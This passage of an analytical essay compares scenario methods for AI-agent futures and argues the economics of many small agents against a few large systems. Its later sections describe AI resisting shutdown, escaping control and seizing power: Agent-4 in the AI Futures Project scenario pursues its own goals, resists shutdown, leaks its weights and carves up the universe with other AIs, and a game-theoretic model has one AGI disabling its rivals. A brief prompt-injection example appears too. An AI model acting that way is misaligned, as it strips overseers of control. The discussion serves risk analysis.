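The Centre for Future Generations comes nearest to giving a reason. It dropped quick uptake, defined as more than a billion people using AI every week, from its parameters. It judged that the number of users depends on what AI can do, who develops it, whether the guardrails work and how fierce the competition is. The same argument applies to the number of agents, N, which is calculated from the budget, the price and the size in the equation N = B / (p × k).

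Deloitte gives a more practical reason. It argues that the transformation is "not simply a question of how many agents an organization deploys", because a company also has to rethink what its people do. The ICO and the Government Office for Science already use adoption as an axis, which looks like a close substitute for the number of agents. A ministry worried about unemployment needs to know how much work AI does, and the number of agents doing it hardly matters.

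Adoption stops being a good substitute for the number of agents when agents are large, which matters for questions about congestion or traceability. An insurer that gives its whole claims department to one large agent has adopted AI as thoroughly as an insurer that runs 1,000 small ones. But the 1,000 agents could flood a hospital's website with requests for records, and if one of them leaked a file, a regulator would have to trace which one.

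Planners also can't infer the number of agents from the number of developers. In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies hold nearly all the market, and teams of agents carry out entire projects in most offices. The scenario has the lowest possible score for distribution and the highest for adoption.

None of the Government Office for Science's scenarios has few agents. Even in Slow Burn, where adoption scores 1, many office workers manage several agents throughout the day. A department that tested its plans only against these scenarios would not test them for a future in which agents stayed rare.

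### What two axes leave out

Two-by-two grids are often criticized for leaving out all but two factors, and the scores above can be used to check this. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are almost in the same position on the ICO's axes. Capability is 3 in both, and adoption is 4 in one and 5 in the other, so a planner using the ICO's grid would probably put both under "Ubiquitous agents". Yet in Augmented Growth unemployment stays stable and allies share safety standards, while in Transformation Economy unemployment reaches the level of a recession and countries like Britain depend on foreign technology. Their cooperation scores are 5 and 1, the widest gap the scale allows.

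Planners try to get around the limit by combining several things into one axis. The ICO uses "capability" to cover autonomy, reliability, the range of tasks an agent can handle and more, and admits that these may not improve together. For example, agents could become much faster without becoming more reliable. The grid has no place for agents that are fast but unreliable, which might be the worst kind for a regulator.

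The other complaint is that the four cells look equally likely because they are the same size. Suppose agents have a 50% chance of becoming highly capable, and the chance of wide adoption is 80% if they do and 20% if they don't. Then "Ubiquitous agents" and "Scarce, simple agents" each have a probability of 40%, and the other two cells have 10% each. These figures are invented, but any strong link between the axes makes some cells more likely than others.

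Multi-factor methods help with the first problem but not the second. The Centre for Future Generations, the Government Office for Science and the OECD team all decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, and five scenarios in a list look just as equally likely as four in a two-by-two grid.

Methods with many factors also have drawbacks. Workshop participants can fill in a two-by-two grid in half a day, while the Centre for Future Generations needed eight months. The Centre concedes that people can disagree about what is plausible or relevant, and that grouping the combinations lost some nuances. Its choices are also harder to dispute than the axes of a grid, because anyone objecting to a nine-factor set has to reconstruct what the team discarded and why.

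People who build a grid also have to fill every cell, including the ones they find odd. The ICO spent only half a day on its grid, but filling it meant working out why people might not use highly capable agents. The reasons it came up with were cost, distrust, unsettled liability and the time it takes to change a business. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI brings wider adoption, and it has no scenario with high capability and low adoption, though its list of limitations acknowledges that such a future is possible.

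### What governments have done with them

The ICO gives the most concrete account of using scenarios. It used its four scenarios to analyze the privacy problems that agents could cause, and concluded that weak agents mostly harm people through errors, while strong ones mostly do so through misuse or by doing exactly what somebody asked. The two kinds of harm call for different work from a regulator.

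The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used its first set of scenarios to test policies, and that the set is in regular demand. The foreword and introduction describe this use only in general terms, so it is hard to tell whether it changed any policy. The Office recommends three exercises: choosing a future that the government wants and working backwards to a plan, testing a policy in every scenario, and checking how a sudden shock would disrupt it. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains the first set, also includes the results of a public engagement exercise on what people thought of the scenarios.

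The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis partly because Norway had used it to plan its security policy. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the four trajectories contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In April 2026, Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund, said that governments should not tie policy to one view of how fast AI will spread (NewsGhana, *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook*). The Fund worked with MIT and others on two scenarios, one with gradual and uneven adoption and one with a fast, widespread rollout. Li said the two could affect jobs, interest rates and public budgets very differently.

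### Testing three policies on the four cells

Three proposals make a useful trial because each acts on something different:

- A *training-compute threshold* obliges developers to pass a safety check before releasing any model trained with more than a set number of operations.
- An *agent identifier* is a number that every deployed agent has to show and that leads back to its principal.
- A *merger rule* lets a competition authority stop one AI developer from buying another.

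The table applies them to the four cells and splits "cheap and few" into its two versions. The entries are judgements, and the reasons follow.

| | Training-compute threshold | Agent identifier | Merger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Costly and few** | Works | Works | Partly: few rivals can afford to compete |
| **Costly and many** | Partly: misses small models | Works if companies run the agents | Works |
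| **Cheap and many** | Fails: too many developers, and small models escape | Partly: misses agents on private machines | Works while there are rivals |
| **Cheap and few (legal limit on agents)** | Partly: doesn't help to enforce the limit | Works | Works |
| **Cheap and few (giant agents)** | Partly: misses long reasoning | Works, but adds little | Partly: can't undo a lead |

The threshold suits conditions where training is expensive and a few developers do it in data centres that are hard to hide. If the price of computing falls tenfold, a $100 million training run costs $10 million, and many more developers can afford to exceed the threshold. Inspectors then have more models to check, while small but capable models, like the ones on laptops in Plateau, fall below the threshold.

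The threshold also becomes outdated in every cell. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a dangerous ability takes 8 × 10²⁶ today. If the trend continued, the computing required would halve three times in two years and reach the threshold, and after that a developer could build the ability without any check. A government can lower the threshold, but it would then also cover more harmless models.

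Giant agents cause a different problem, because much of their ability can come from the computing they use while they work. By Ord's figures, using 100 times as much computing for reasoning can improve performance as much as using roughly 9 to 100 times as much for training. A model trained with a tenth of the threshold amount could then perform like one trained with about one to ten times the threshold. The rule would also have to cover computing used in operation, which is harder to check before release because the customer decides how long the agent reasons.

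The timing of a ban also matters, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, the US, the EU and China ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only after criminals have the models.

The number of identifiers an operator needs depends on whether the law counts deployed agents or instances. The insurer with 20 deployed agents and 1,000 instances would need 20 identifiers if the law counts agents and 1,000 if it counts instances, with hundreds of those expiring every night. Numbering the deployed agents is more practical, and each instance can carry its agent's number. Registration also has to be automatic. A $5 fee is trivial for an agent that costs $10 a day and runs for a year, but it is five times the running cost of an agent that costs $1 a day and runs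 for one day.

The scheme is easy to run when there are few agents. It adds little for a giant agent, since everybody already knows whose it is. If the law limits the number of agents, the scheme helps enforce that limit, because any program that acts without a human's approval and has no number is suspect. The scheme also works for costly teams of agents, because the companies that run them have contracts and reputations to lose.

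Registration is harder to enforce when anybody can run an agent at home on an open-weight model. Honest owners will register, and a bank can turn away agents without an identifier, but a criminal can avoid the places that check. In Open Frontier, rogue systems coordinate vast numbers of instances and evade attempts to shut them down, and they would be unlikely to register. Tiny agents on open models could cause the same problem in "costly and many", which is why that entry contains an "if".

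The merger rule works with any number of agents, as long as several developers compete and one of them might buy another. But developers can disappear without a merger. In Transformation Economy, some competitors collapse after losing their customers to the two leaders, and a competition authority can't order customers to return. Costly computing makes such collapses more likely because fewer companies can pay for the next training run. A merger rule also doesn't cover a developer that became dominant through its own research. In Take-Off, the American government and the leading companies combine in a public-private partnership, which no authority below that government is likely to block.

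The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can use them to test British policy. For the same reason, a government that could impose the legal limit on agents should treat that limit as a fourth proposal to test. The limit is still a scenario for the insurer, or for a small country that would have to follow rules made elsewhere.

The identifier works in three of the four cells, the merger rule works in two and in one version of a third, and the threshold works fully in only one. But the identifier is weak in the cell with the most agents, where people would need it most. Several entries also depend on factors that neither axis covers: whether open-weight models are good enough to replace a vendor's, how many developers are left, and whether ability comes from training or from reasoning. A planner who has only the price and the number of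 agents therefore can't fill in the table.

The Government Office for Science suggests separating what an organisation can do now from what depends on influencing others. Of the three measures, the identifier is the only one the insurer could begin without waiting for a law. The insurer could refuse any claim from an agent that doesn't show whom it acts for.

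## The case for many small agents

People who expect a world of many small agents mostly argue from cost. They think most work is easy enough for a cheap system, and that buyers won't pay for more intelligence than a job needs. A second argument, about reliability, is older than language models.

### Ants and robots

*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, 2004) contrasts deliberative agents, which reason about data, plan and negotiate, with simple agents, which do little or none of this and mostly react to whatever is near them, as ants do. The paper credits large groups of simple agents with robustness, flexibility and scalability. A simple agent is less likely to fail, and if it does, its owner can remove it with little effect on the rest. Adding more agents requires no change to their control programs. Groups of deliberative agents could grow to a few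 dozen at most before coordination became too burdensome.

A group of simple agents can also be easier to predict than any one member, because their random differences tend to cancel out. In one model of how ants divide up tasks, a simple equation for the average matched the exact calculation with as few as ten ants.

This works only if the agents are fairly independent. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of making an error each day. If the errors are independent, the expected number is 50 a day, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 70, and there can be 150 errors on a bad day. Copies of one model, like the AI shoppers in Hadfield and Koh's market, are unlikely to be independent.

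The 2004 argument therefore supports today's small agents less than it seems to. An agent built on a small language model still plans, keeps a record of its actions and exchanges messages with other agents. It is deliberative by the standards of 2004, however few parameters it has, so it still has coordination overhead.

### From good-enough models to patchwork AGI

The fullest economic argument comes from five researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*. It goes roughly as follows:

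1. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) costs too much for the vast majority of tasks, because its extra quality is rarely worth the extra money.
2. Businesses therefore often choose cheaper models that are good enough.
3. Their demand supports a growing number of specialised agents, each suited to a particular need.
4. Progress then depends less on building one model that can do everything and more on software that sends each task to the right agent.
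5. Agents delegate work to one another, and the network becomes able to do things that none of its members can do alone.

If the network's combined skills eventually cover everything people can routinely do, the paper calls the result a *patchwork AGI*. No single agent in it is generally intelligent. The paper gives the example of producing a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trend, and the first writes the summary.

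The agents in such a network can differ in their tools and surrounding software while running on the same underlying model. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage, since copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting goals. A patchwork AGI could therefore consist of many agents and very few models.

Groups of agents could also develop broad abilities without anybody noticing. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but there is no equivalent point at which to test a network, because nobody releases one. The researchers suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They also propose safeguards for markets in which agents trade with each other.

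How fast this happens depends on what they call transaction costs, the trouble and expense of putting agents to work. Electricity and information technology took years to raise productivity because companies first had to reorganise around them. Shared standards could shorten the wait for agents. Two already exist: the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data and tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies hand tasks to each other.

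The first three steps of the argument could be right and the last one wrong. A market full of agents that book trains and read invoices might thrive for decades without adding up to general intelligence. A patchwork AGI also has to arrive before a single model becomes general. The paper's evidence that single models were far from general included their short time horizons, since most could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. This evidence quickly became outdated. METR, the research group that measures these horizons, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Long software tasks are only one kind of skill, so this doesn't refute the patchwork hypothesis, but single models are also gaining abilities they lacked.

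### How much of an agent's work is easy?

Peter Belcak and colleagues argued for small models in NVIDIA's position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They call a language model small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also argues for using small models by default, with large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases.

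The paper's central observation is that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do. It mostly calls the model to interpret a command, fill in a fixed format or summarise a document. A small model trained on those few jobs should do them adequately, and running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper also describes how a company can switch to small models. The company records its agent's calls, removes private data, groups similar calls and trains a small model on each group. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to train each model.

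Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could reliably handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company. For two other open-source agents, Open Operator and Cradle, they estimate 40% and 70%. These figures are judgements, and the paper reports no test in which small models replaced large ones for these calls.

The saving depends more on the share of spending that moves to the small model than on how much cheaper that model is. If a fraction f of the spending moves to a model that is c times cheaper, the new bill is 1 − f + f/c of the old one. With f at 60%, the bill falls to 46% of the original when the small model is 10 times cheaper and to 42% when it is 30 times cheaper. Even a free small model would leave 40%. Moving 60% of the calls may move much less than 60% of the spending if the difficult calls are also the long ones.

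NVIDIA has a commercial interest in small models. Its *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI* presents the paper's argument alongside the company's Nemotron small models and its NeMo software for customising them. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run large models in data centres, so it stands to profit whether agents use small models or large ones.

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, October 2026) provides a better test. It studies a home-automation system that makes five kinds of call: identifying what the user wants, classifying requests about the system, turning a request into device commands, planning an automation and writing its code. The researchers ran 280 test cases through seven local models and two of Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. On four of the five kinds of call, the best local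 model was statistically indistinguishable from both hosted models. On writing code, it got 80% correct, while the hosted models got 94% and 100%.

They then gave the live system 46 requests under three arrangements, and a person judged whether each had worked:

| Calls sent to the hosted model | Requests handled properly | Hosted bill |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | $2.47 |
| Planning and code only | 39 | $0.70 |
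| None | 36 | $0 |

The middle arrangement cost 28% as much as the first and did almost as well. The savings were large because the expensive call wasn't difficult. In the 280 test cases, 81% of the hosted spending went on turning requests into device commands, since that prompt has to list every device in the building. A mid-sized local model got 96% of those commands right.

This is good evidence for a mixture of models, though the live test covered one installation and had a single judge, who knew which arrangement was running. It also shows why "good enough" needs checking. When users asked for a device that the building didn't have, one small model operated something anyway 87% of the time. Another avoided this mistake by refusing every request. A model with 4 billion parameters did worse at device commands than the 2-billion-parameter model from the same family, so a buyer can't assume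 that a larger model will do better.

### Paying for routing, checking and integration

In the home-automation system, the type of each call is known in advance, so choosing a model costs nothing. A company that receives many kinds of requests needs a router, a program that assigns each job to a model, and routers vary widely in performance. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports a router that was more accurate than the best single model and cost 59% less, on tasks where the model has to call other software. *ORACLE* (2026) tested another group's published router on 274 tasks and found it 5.1 percentage points less accurate than the best single model. That router used only two or three of its eight available models.

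Even a good router makes some mistakes, and somebody has to pay for them. *AgentRouter* (2026) compares four earlier routing methods with sending every step to the most expensive model. The models are old (GPT-4o and Llama 3), but the pattern is useful. The last two columns apply the results to the insurer from earlier, whose agent costs $0.80 per claim and mishandles a fifth of them, at $5 of a clerk's time for each:

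| Method | Cut in AI bill | Tasks completed, relative to the expensive model | Insurer saves per claim | Extra clerk time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM | 31% | 94.2% | 25¢ | 23¢ |
| FrugalGPT | 44% | 96.8% | 35¢ | 13¢ |
| DAAO | 36% | 98.1% | 29¢ | 8¢ |
| Budget-Aware | 53% | 95.6% | 42¢ | 18¢ |

All four save money, although RouteLLM barely does. If each mishandled claim cost $20 to fix, all four would lose money. So the economic argument is strongest for work where errors cost little or are easy to spot, and much weaker for work like medicine or large payments.

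Coordination also costs money. *AOrchestra* (2026) trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to manage other agents. Training raised its accuracy on a test of general assistants from 57% to 68%, but also raised the average cost of a task by $0.32 and the total number of attempts by 56%. The gain in accuracy could be worth an extra $0.32, but that amount would add 40% to the insurer's bill for a claim.

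Integration is mostly a fixed cost, so cheaper computing can weaken the case for specialists. Suppose the insurer can replace its $0.80 agent with a specialist that costs $0.08 per claim, plus $20,000 to train, test and connect. The specialist breaks even after about 28,000 claims. If all computing then becomes ten times cheaper, the specialist is still a tenth of the price, but it saves only 7 cents per claim and takes about 280,000 claims to break even. At that point many buyers would use the large model for everything. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models may still be slightly cheaper if frontier models become much cheaper, but a slight saving may not cover the fixed cost. Their argument holds only if the cost of integration falls about as fast as the price of computation.

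### Mainframes, personal computers and the cloud

Ramesh Raskar, an associate professor at the MIT Media Lab, expects agents to follow the path of computers. Today's AI runs in big data centres, as early computing ran on mainframes that only large organisations could afford. As the cost falls, he argues, individuals and small organisations will get their own AI. In Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Raskar describes a world of billions or trillions of agents, with five or ten for each person and others for every city, car and fridge.

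Carnegie Mellon's brief from July 2025 describes how the shift might begin. DeepSeek's reasoning model reportedly cost a tenth as much to run as comparable OpenAI models, and anybody could download it. The brief predicts "triage" systems that handle simple tasks on a phone or an office server and send harder ones to the cloud. Local agents respond faster and keep sensitive data on local devices. But the brief warns that such systems could require so much expertise and equipment that only rich institutions could run them.

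The comparison with personal computers leaves out that much of computing later moved back into data centres. Hardware that many customers share is busy for more of the day, so the cost of idle time per job is lower. The home-automation study can illustrate this because it counted local calls as free, although it ran them on an NVIDIA machine with 128 GB of memory, supplied under an NVIDIA grant. The mixed arrangement saved $1.77 over 46 requests, or nearly 4 cents each. If such a machine costs $4,000, it pays for itself after about 104,000 requests, ignoring electricity. That would take almost six years for a household that makes 50 requests a day and three and a half months for an office that makes 1,000 a day.

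A cloud company can keep a machine busier than either. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge this objection. They concede that a specialised model is harder to keep fully used than a general one, that running costs often go uncounted, and that "the jury is still out". They expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help.

The objection applies more to local agents than to small ones, since a small model is also cheap to run in a data centre. The likely outcome is then many small agents running on computers owned by a few companies. Cloud providers are also moving into local computing. Carnegie Mellon notes that Microsoft and Google already sell versions of their infrastructure that run on a customer's own premises. Raskar himself thinks nine out of ten possible paths lead to agents under corporate control. To improve the odds, he runs Project NANDA, which works on open systems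 for identifying and finding agents. His comparison may therefore hold for the number of agents but not for who controls them.

### Small on purpose

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues favour small agents for a different reason, which is safety. They propose that developers deliberately limit what each agent knows, what it can do and how much computing it gets, then combine the agents into systems that can do more than any single agent. They accept that this yields less general ability per unit of computing, but think the loss is worthwhile because smaller agents make it easier to restrict harmful abilities, isolate failures and check behaviour.

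One of their examples is an office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page could make it send out the private data. The insurer faces the same danger with claimants' letters. It could have one agent read the letters and fill in a form. A second agent, which sees only the form, would look up the policy and make the payment. A letter with hidden instructions would then reach only an agent that has no access to policies or money. An attacker could still try to get false information into the form, so the second agent would need to check the form.

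Hyland and colleagues admit that coordination may cost more than specialists save. Some work, such as open-ended research, is also hard to divide. The ability to plan or persuade is both useful and dangerous, so developers can't always remove the danger without losing the usefulness. If frontier models become very cheap, the economic case for small agents weakens, but the safety case still holds. Buyers would then have to choose limits that make their agents less capable, and many won't unless a law or an insurer requires it.

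The proposal also depends on what kind of agent assigns the work. If that agent can see every file and use every tool, it is a large agent with small assistants, and an attacker needs to fool only that agent. The researchers suggest using several coordinators that have narrow duties and check one another, which would require more coordination.

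## The case for a few large systems

Some researchers expect a few large systems, with small agents as their assistants, to run much of the economy. Each system may run as millions of instances, but those instances would share one set of goals and pool what they learn. In an interview recorded in September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and his host, Rodriguez, discussed a world in which a handful of superintelligent systems control everything, from robot armies to the information people see.

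The case for a few large systems rests on four claims. First, training the best model costs so much that only a few developers can afford it. Second, a system whose parts share their knowledge wastes less effort than a market of separate agents. Third, AI that speeds up AI research lets the leading developer widen its lead. Fourth, developers merge, either because they fear falling behind or because a government makes them. If all four hold, a few systems end up with most of the power even when computing is cheap, and small agents survive mainly as their assistants.

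### One training bill, many customers

A large developer can spread the cost of training over more customers, and it also gets more work out of each unit of computing, as Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains. A developer with twice as much computing can run twice as many copies of its model, which doubles its output if prices hold. It can also train a better model, so that each copy gets more done. If the better model does 20% more work with the same computing (an invented figure), the developer's output is 2.4 times what it was. Two separate developers of the original size would together produce only twice as much as one, so they have a reason to merge.

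The research organisation Forethought, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), accepts that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers but doubts that it will fall to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can take half the market and still cover its training costs. Suppose customers pay $300 billion a year on top of the cost of running the models, and training a frontier model costs $40 billion a year. The market can then support seven developers. If training becomes ten times as expensive and that revenue grows fivefold, the market can support three.

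This arithmetic assumes that rivals don't undercut each other. If a price war halved the $1.5 trillion of revenue, the remaining $750 billion would cover only one $400 billion training bill. Forethought points to two factors that could still favor several developers, which are antitrust law and the chance that competition produces enough innovation to repay the cost of training several models. Fixed costs are therefore a good reason to expect few developers, but only weak evidence that there will be just one.

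### Work without bargaining

Ordinary companies have economies of scale too, yet none has taken over the economy. Wei Dai, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), attributes this to the cost of coordinating people, which grows faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or obstruct each other, and 1,000 employees form 499,500. At the insurer, a claims manager who earns a bonus for closing files quickly has a reason to hide the ones that went wrong, so the company pays auditors to find them. If AI systems did every job and all pursued the chief executive's aims, most of that expense would disappear and the company could keep growing.

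Mergers between monopolies would also remove a layer of profit. A chipmaker with no competitors adds a margin to its price, and a cloud company with no competitors adds another. If they merge, the chipmaker's margin disappears, and the merged company can sell more at a lower price. Looking at efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run everything.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies would plan every product and review every change to the code, and a central system would absorb what they learned. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for that central system, because a single good decision might be worth billions. The same money would pay for about 27 million agents at $10 a day each.

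*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, by Goldfarb, discusses a more formal version of this argument, an economic model by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. In the model, a company's headquarters leaves decisions to local decision-makers because they know things they can't easily pass on. AI could capture that knowledge and help headquarters process it, which would remove much of the reason to decentralise.

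The LessWrong essay *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* argues that prices and contracts exist because people can't read each other's minds or copy each other's skills, so a system whose parts could do both wouldn't need prices or contracts. As evidence, it points out that the same few frontier models are the best at nearly every task, and that a specialised model usually loses its edge within months, when the next general model comes out.

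It is unclear whether AI systems would escape coordination costs. Dai's argument covers only conflicts of interest, and it holds only if every copy reliably shares the same aim, which no developer knows how to guarantee. Even copies with the same aim would have to share information, because a copy that has spent a year on factory fires has learned things that a copy working on motor claims hasn't.

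Commenters on the LessWrong essay doubted that copies of a model could easily share what they learn. One copy can paste its notes into another, but the second can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A developer could train the shared model on what every copy has learned, but models can't yet learn continually, and new training might overwrite older skills. One commenter compared this to software, where any programmer can copy a function from another project but making it fit takes a lot of work. The essay's author replied that most jobs need little private knowledge, since people become competent in half a year to three years, and that a summary would usually be enough. Neither side offered measurements.

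Patel gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He expects companies to become much larger but doesn't think one company will inevitably take over the economy, because internal plans need the outside check of profits and losses. A company that had absorbed all its competitors and suppliers would have no market prices by which to judge whether it was wasting money. He also expects the old conflicts of interest to be replaced by a new one between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing. Expecting larger companies but not necessarily a single one seems the most reasonable reading of the argument, since lower coordination costs are a reason to expect bigger companies, but a single company would also require those costs to fall almost to zero.

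### A lead that feeds itself

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research. With this help, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they otherwise would, then twice as fast, then three times as fast. Its rivals have weaker models and so get less help.

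*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how such a lead could become decisive. In his example, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine slow months followed by three fast ones. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival finishes the slow part. The lead is still six months, but the difference in ability is now enormous.

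That difference might not last. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that faster research also reaches its limits sooner. If ordinary researchers would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, researchers working 100 times as fast would hit them in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then slow down, and the rival could reach the same level six months later. The lead becomes permanent only if progress has no nearby limit or the leader uses those six months to stop the rival.

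A leading developer also has to stay ahead as others copy its work. In *AI 2027*, several public models, one of them open-weight, match OpenBrain's older model within months, and Chinese spies steal a newer one. The LessWrong essay predicts one universal model because AI companies quickly absorb each other's innovations, but this also makes it harder for any one developer to stay ahead. Patel thinks data and trade secrets will be the hardest things to copy. A carmaker could reproduce the skills of Tesla's engineers, but it wouldn't have Tesla's millions of hours of driving records.

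In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) considers several competing systems more likely than one, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is slow to expand and the gaps between competitors are narrow. Forethought takes the danger of a runaway leader more seriously but thinks governments could prevent it. For example, they could require the leader to sell its rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much computing as its best one, after adjusting for better algorithms. Rivals could then never fall much more than tenfold behind by that measure. The leader would still be hugely powerful, and a government would have to impose the rule while it still could.

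### Attack, defence and delay

A leader that wanted to stop its rivals for good would have to act before they could protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a series of models of this contest to estimate the chance of a *unipolar* outcome, in which one system dominates. They assume that at least one AGI exists that plans strategically and seeks power. (They also argue that several such systems would probably be safer for humanity than one.)

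In the simplest model there are two AGIs. The first tries to disable the second permanently, and the second tries to make itself safe. The first wins if

a < l + d

where a is the time it takes to prepare an attack, d is the time it takes to prepare a defence, and l is how far the second AGI lags behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. With a lag of 15 days, the second AGI is safe on day 18 and survives. With a lag of 60 days, the attack comes before it has even started to prepare.

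Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use probabilities. If each duration in the first case is uncertain by a few days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. With a lag of 27 days, the same formula gives 50%. In another of their examples, someone who expects a lag of months but thinks attack and defence take days should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. That figure depends heavily on the belief that one AGI could permanently disable another within days, for which there is no direct evidence.

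Several factors change the odds:

| Factor | One dominant system becomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities improve in sudden jumps | More likely | The second system may be far behind |
| Attack is quicker than defence | More likely | The second system can't protect itself in time, even with no lag |
| More developers work near the frontier | Less likely | Lags shrink, and the leader has to beat every rival |
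| A failed attack brings retaliation or lost trade | Less likely | The leader has to be surer of winning |
| No system knows whether it is ahead | Less likely | Each has more reason to defend itself |

The main evidence offered that attack is quicker comes from cybersecurity. If a system has 100 flaws and each side has time to find one, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. But a defender with enough resources to find and fix all 100 is safe, so the advantage can shift to the defender as both sides invest more.

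The leader's chance of beating all its rivals depends heavily on how many there are. If it has a 90% chance of beating any one rival and the contests are independent, it has a 59% chance of beating all of five rivals and a 35% chance of beating all of ten. But the contests may not be independent, because rivals with similar designs might share a weakness that lets one method of attack work on all of them.

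Penalties matter because they might deter an AGI from attacking even when it could win. Suppose it values victory at 100 and peace at 60. If a failed attack is worth 50 to it, attacking is better whenever its chance of success is above 20%. If a failed attack is worth nothing, that threshold rises to 60%.

In this model, it makes no difference how quickly an AGI becomes powerful, because both AGIs need the same time and it cancels out. That contradicts Bostrom, who expected the leader to gain from a takeoff that speeds up. The disagreement arises because, in the model, a finished defence always works, however strong the attacker is. If strength matters as well as timing, Bostrom's example applies again. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave the question open.

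### Three systems and a treaty

The model also assumes that AGIs can't settle their differences by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that fighting can be rational when neither side can trust the other to keep a promise. If the weaker AGI made concessions, the stronger one would still gain by attacking afterwards.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a scenario in which they do find a way to bargain. It begins in January 2027 with four developers. OpenBrain leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by about a month, and the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind. In October, NeuroMorph merges with Elaris because both fear that OpenBrain will win. OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, turns out to have goals of its own, and the US government orders the company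 to shut it down. In November the government transfers most of OpenBrain's computing to Elaris, which reduces the four developers to two in less than a year.

Agent-4 has meanwhile helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, formed an alliance with DeepCent's model and published its own parameters online. By December three systems matter:

| System | What it controls | Its share of space under the final deal |
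|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | DeepCent's research and much of China's military technology | 50% |
| Agent-4 | Copies in more than a dozen countries, with access to weapons there | 25% |
| Elara-3 | More than 300,000 automated researchers in America's merged project, under government oversight | 25%, for the US and its allies |

Iran bombs an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and that Elara-3 will soon overtake them. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the universe, and Elara-3 accepts on America's behalf. Because the three systems don't trust each other, they design a fourth, Consensus-1, with the power to enforce the deal. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

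Kokotajlo, whose group published the scenario, says it feels a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the US might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. The scenario's author chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model. Because the scenario is a story, we can't use it to estimate how likely a few large systems are, but it shows how a close race between four developers could produce them.

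Open-weight models are usually assumed to spread power, but they do so only if the people who download them can make them serve their own purposes. After Agent-4 publishes its parameters, any government with enough computing power can run it. But every copy keeps Agent-4's goals and resists attempts to change them, so the additional instances and hosts create no new independent power.

### One Western project or several

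Governments could merge developers. In *AI 2027*, China puts nearly half of its AI computing into a collective led by one company. Dai thought some countries might place all their productive resources under one AGI to outcompete countries that wouldn't.

Forethought asks whether the West should have a single AGI project, and finds that most of the effects could go either way. A single project would reduce domestic competition, but regulation could also restrain it, and competing companies have a reason to expose each other's failings. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the lead over China and leave time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, and a large American project might be bureaucratic. A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting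 target.

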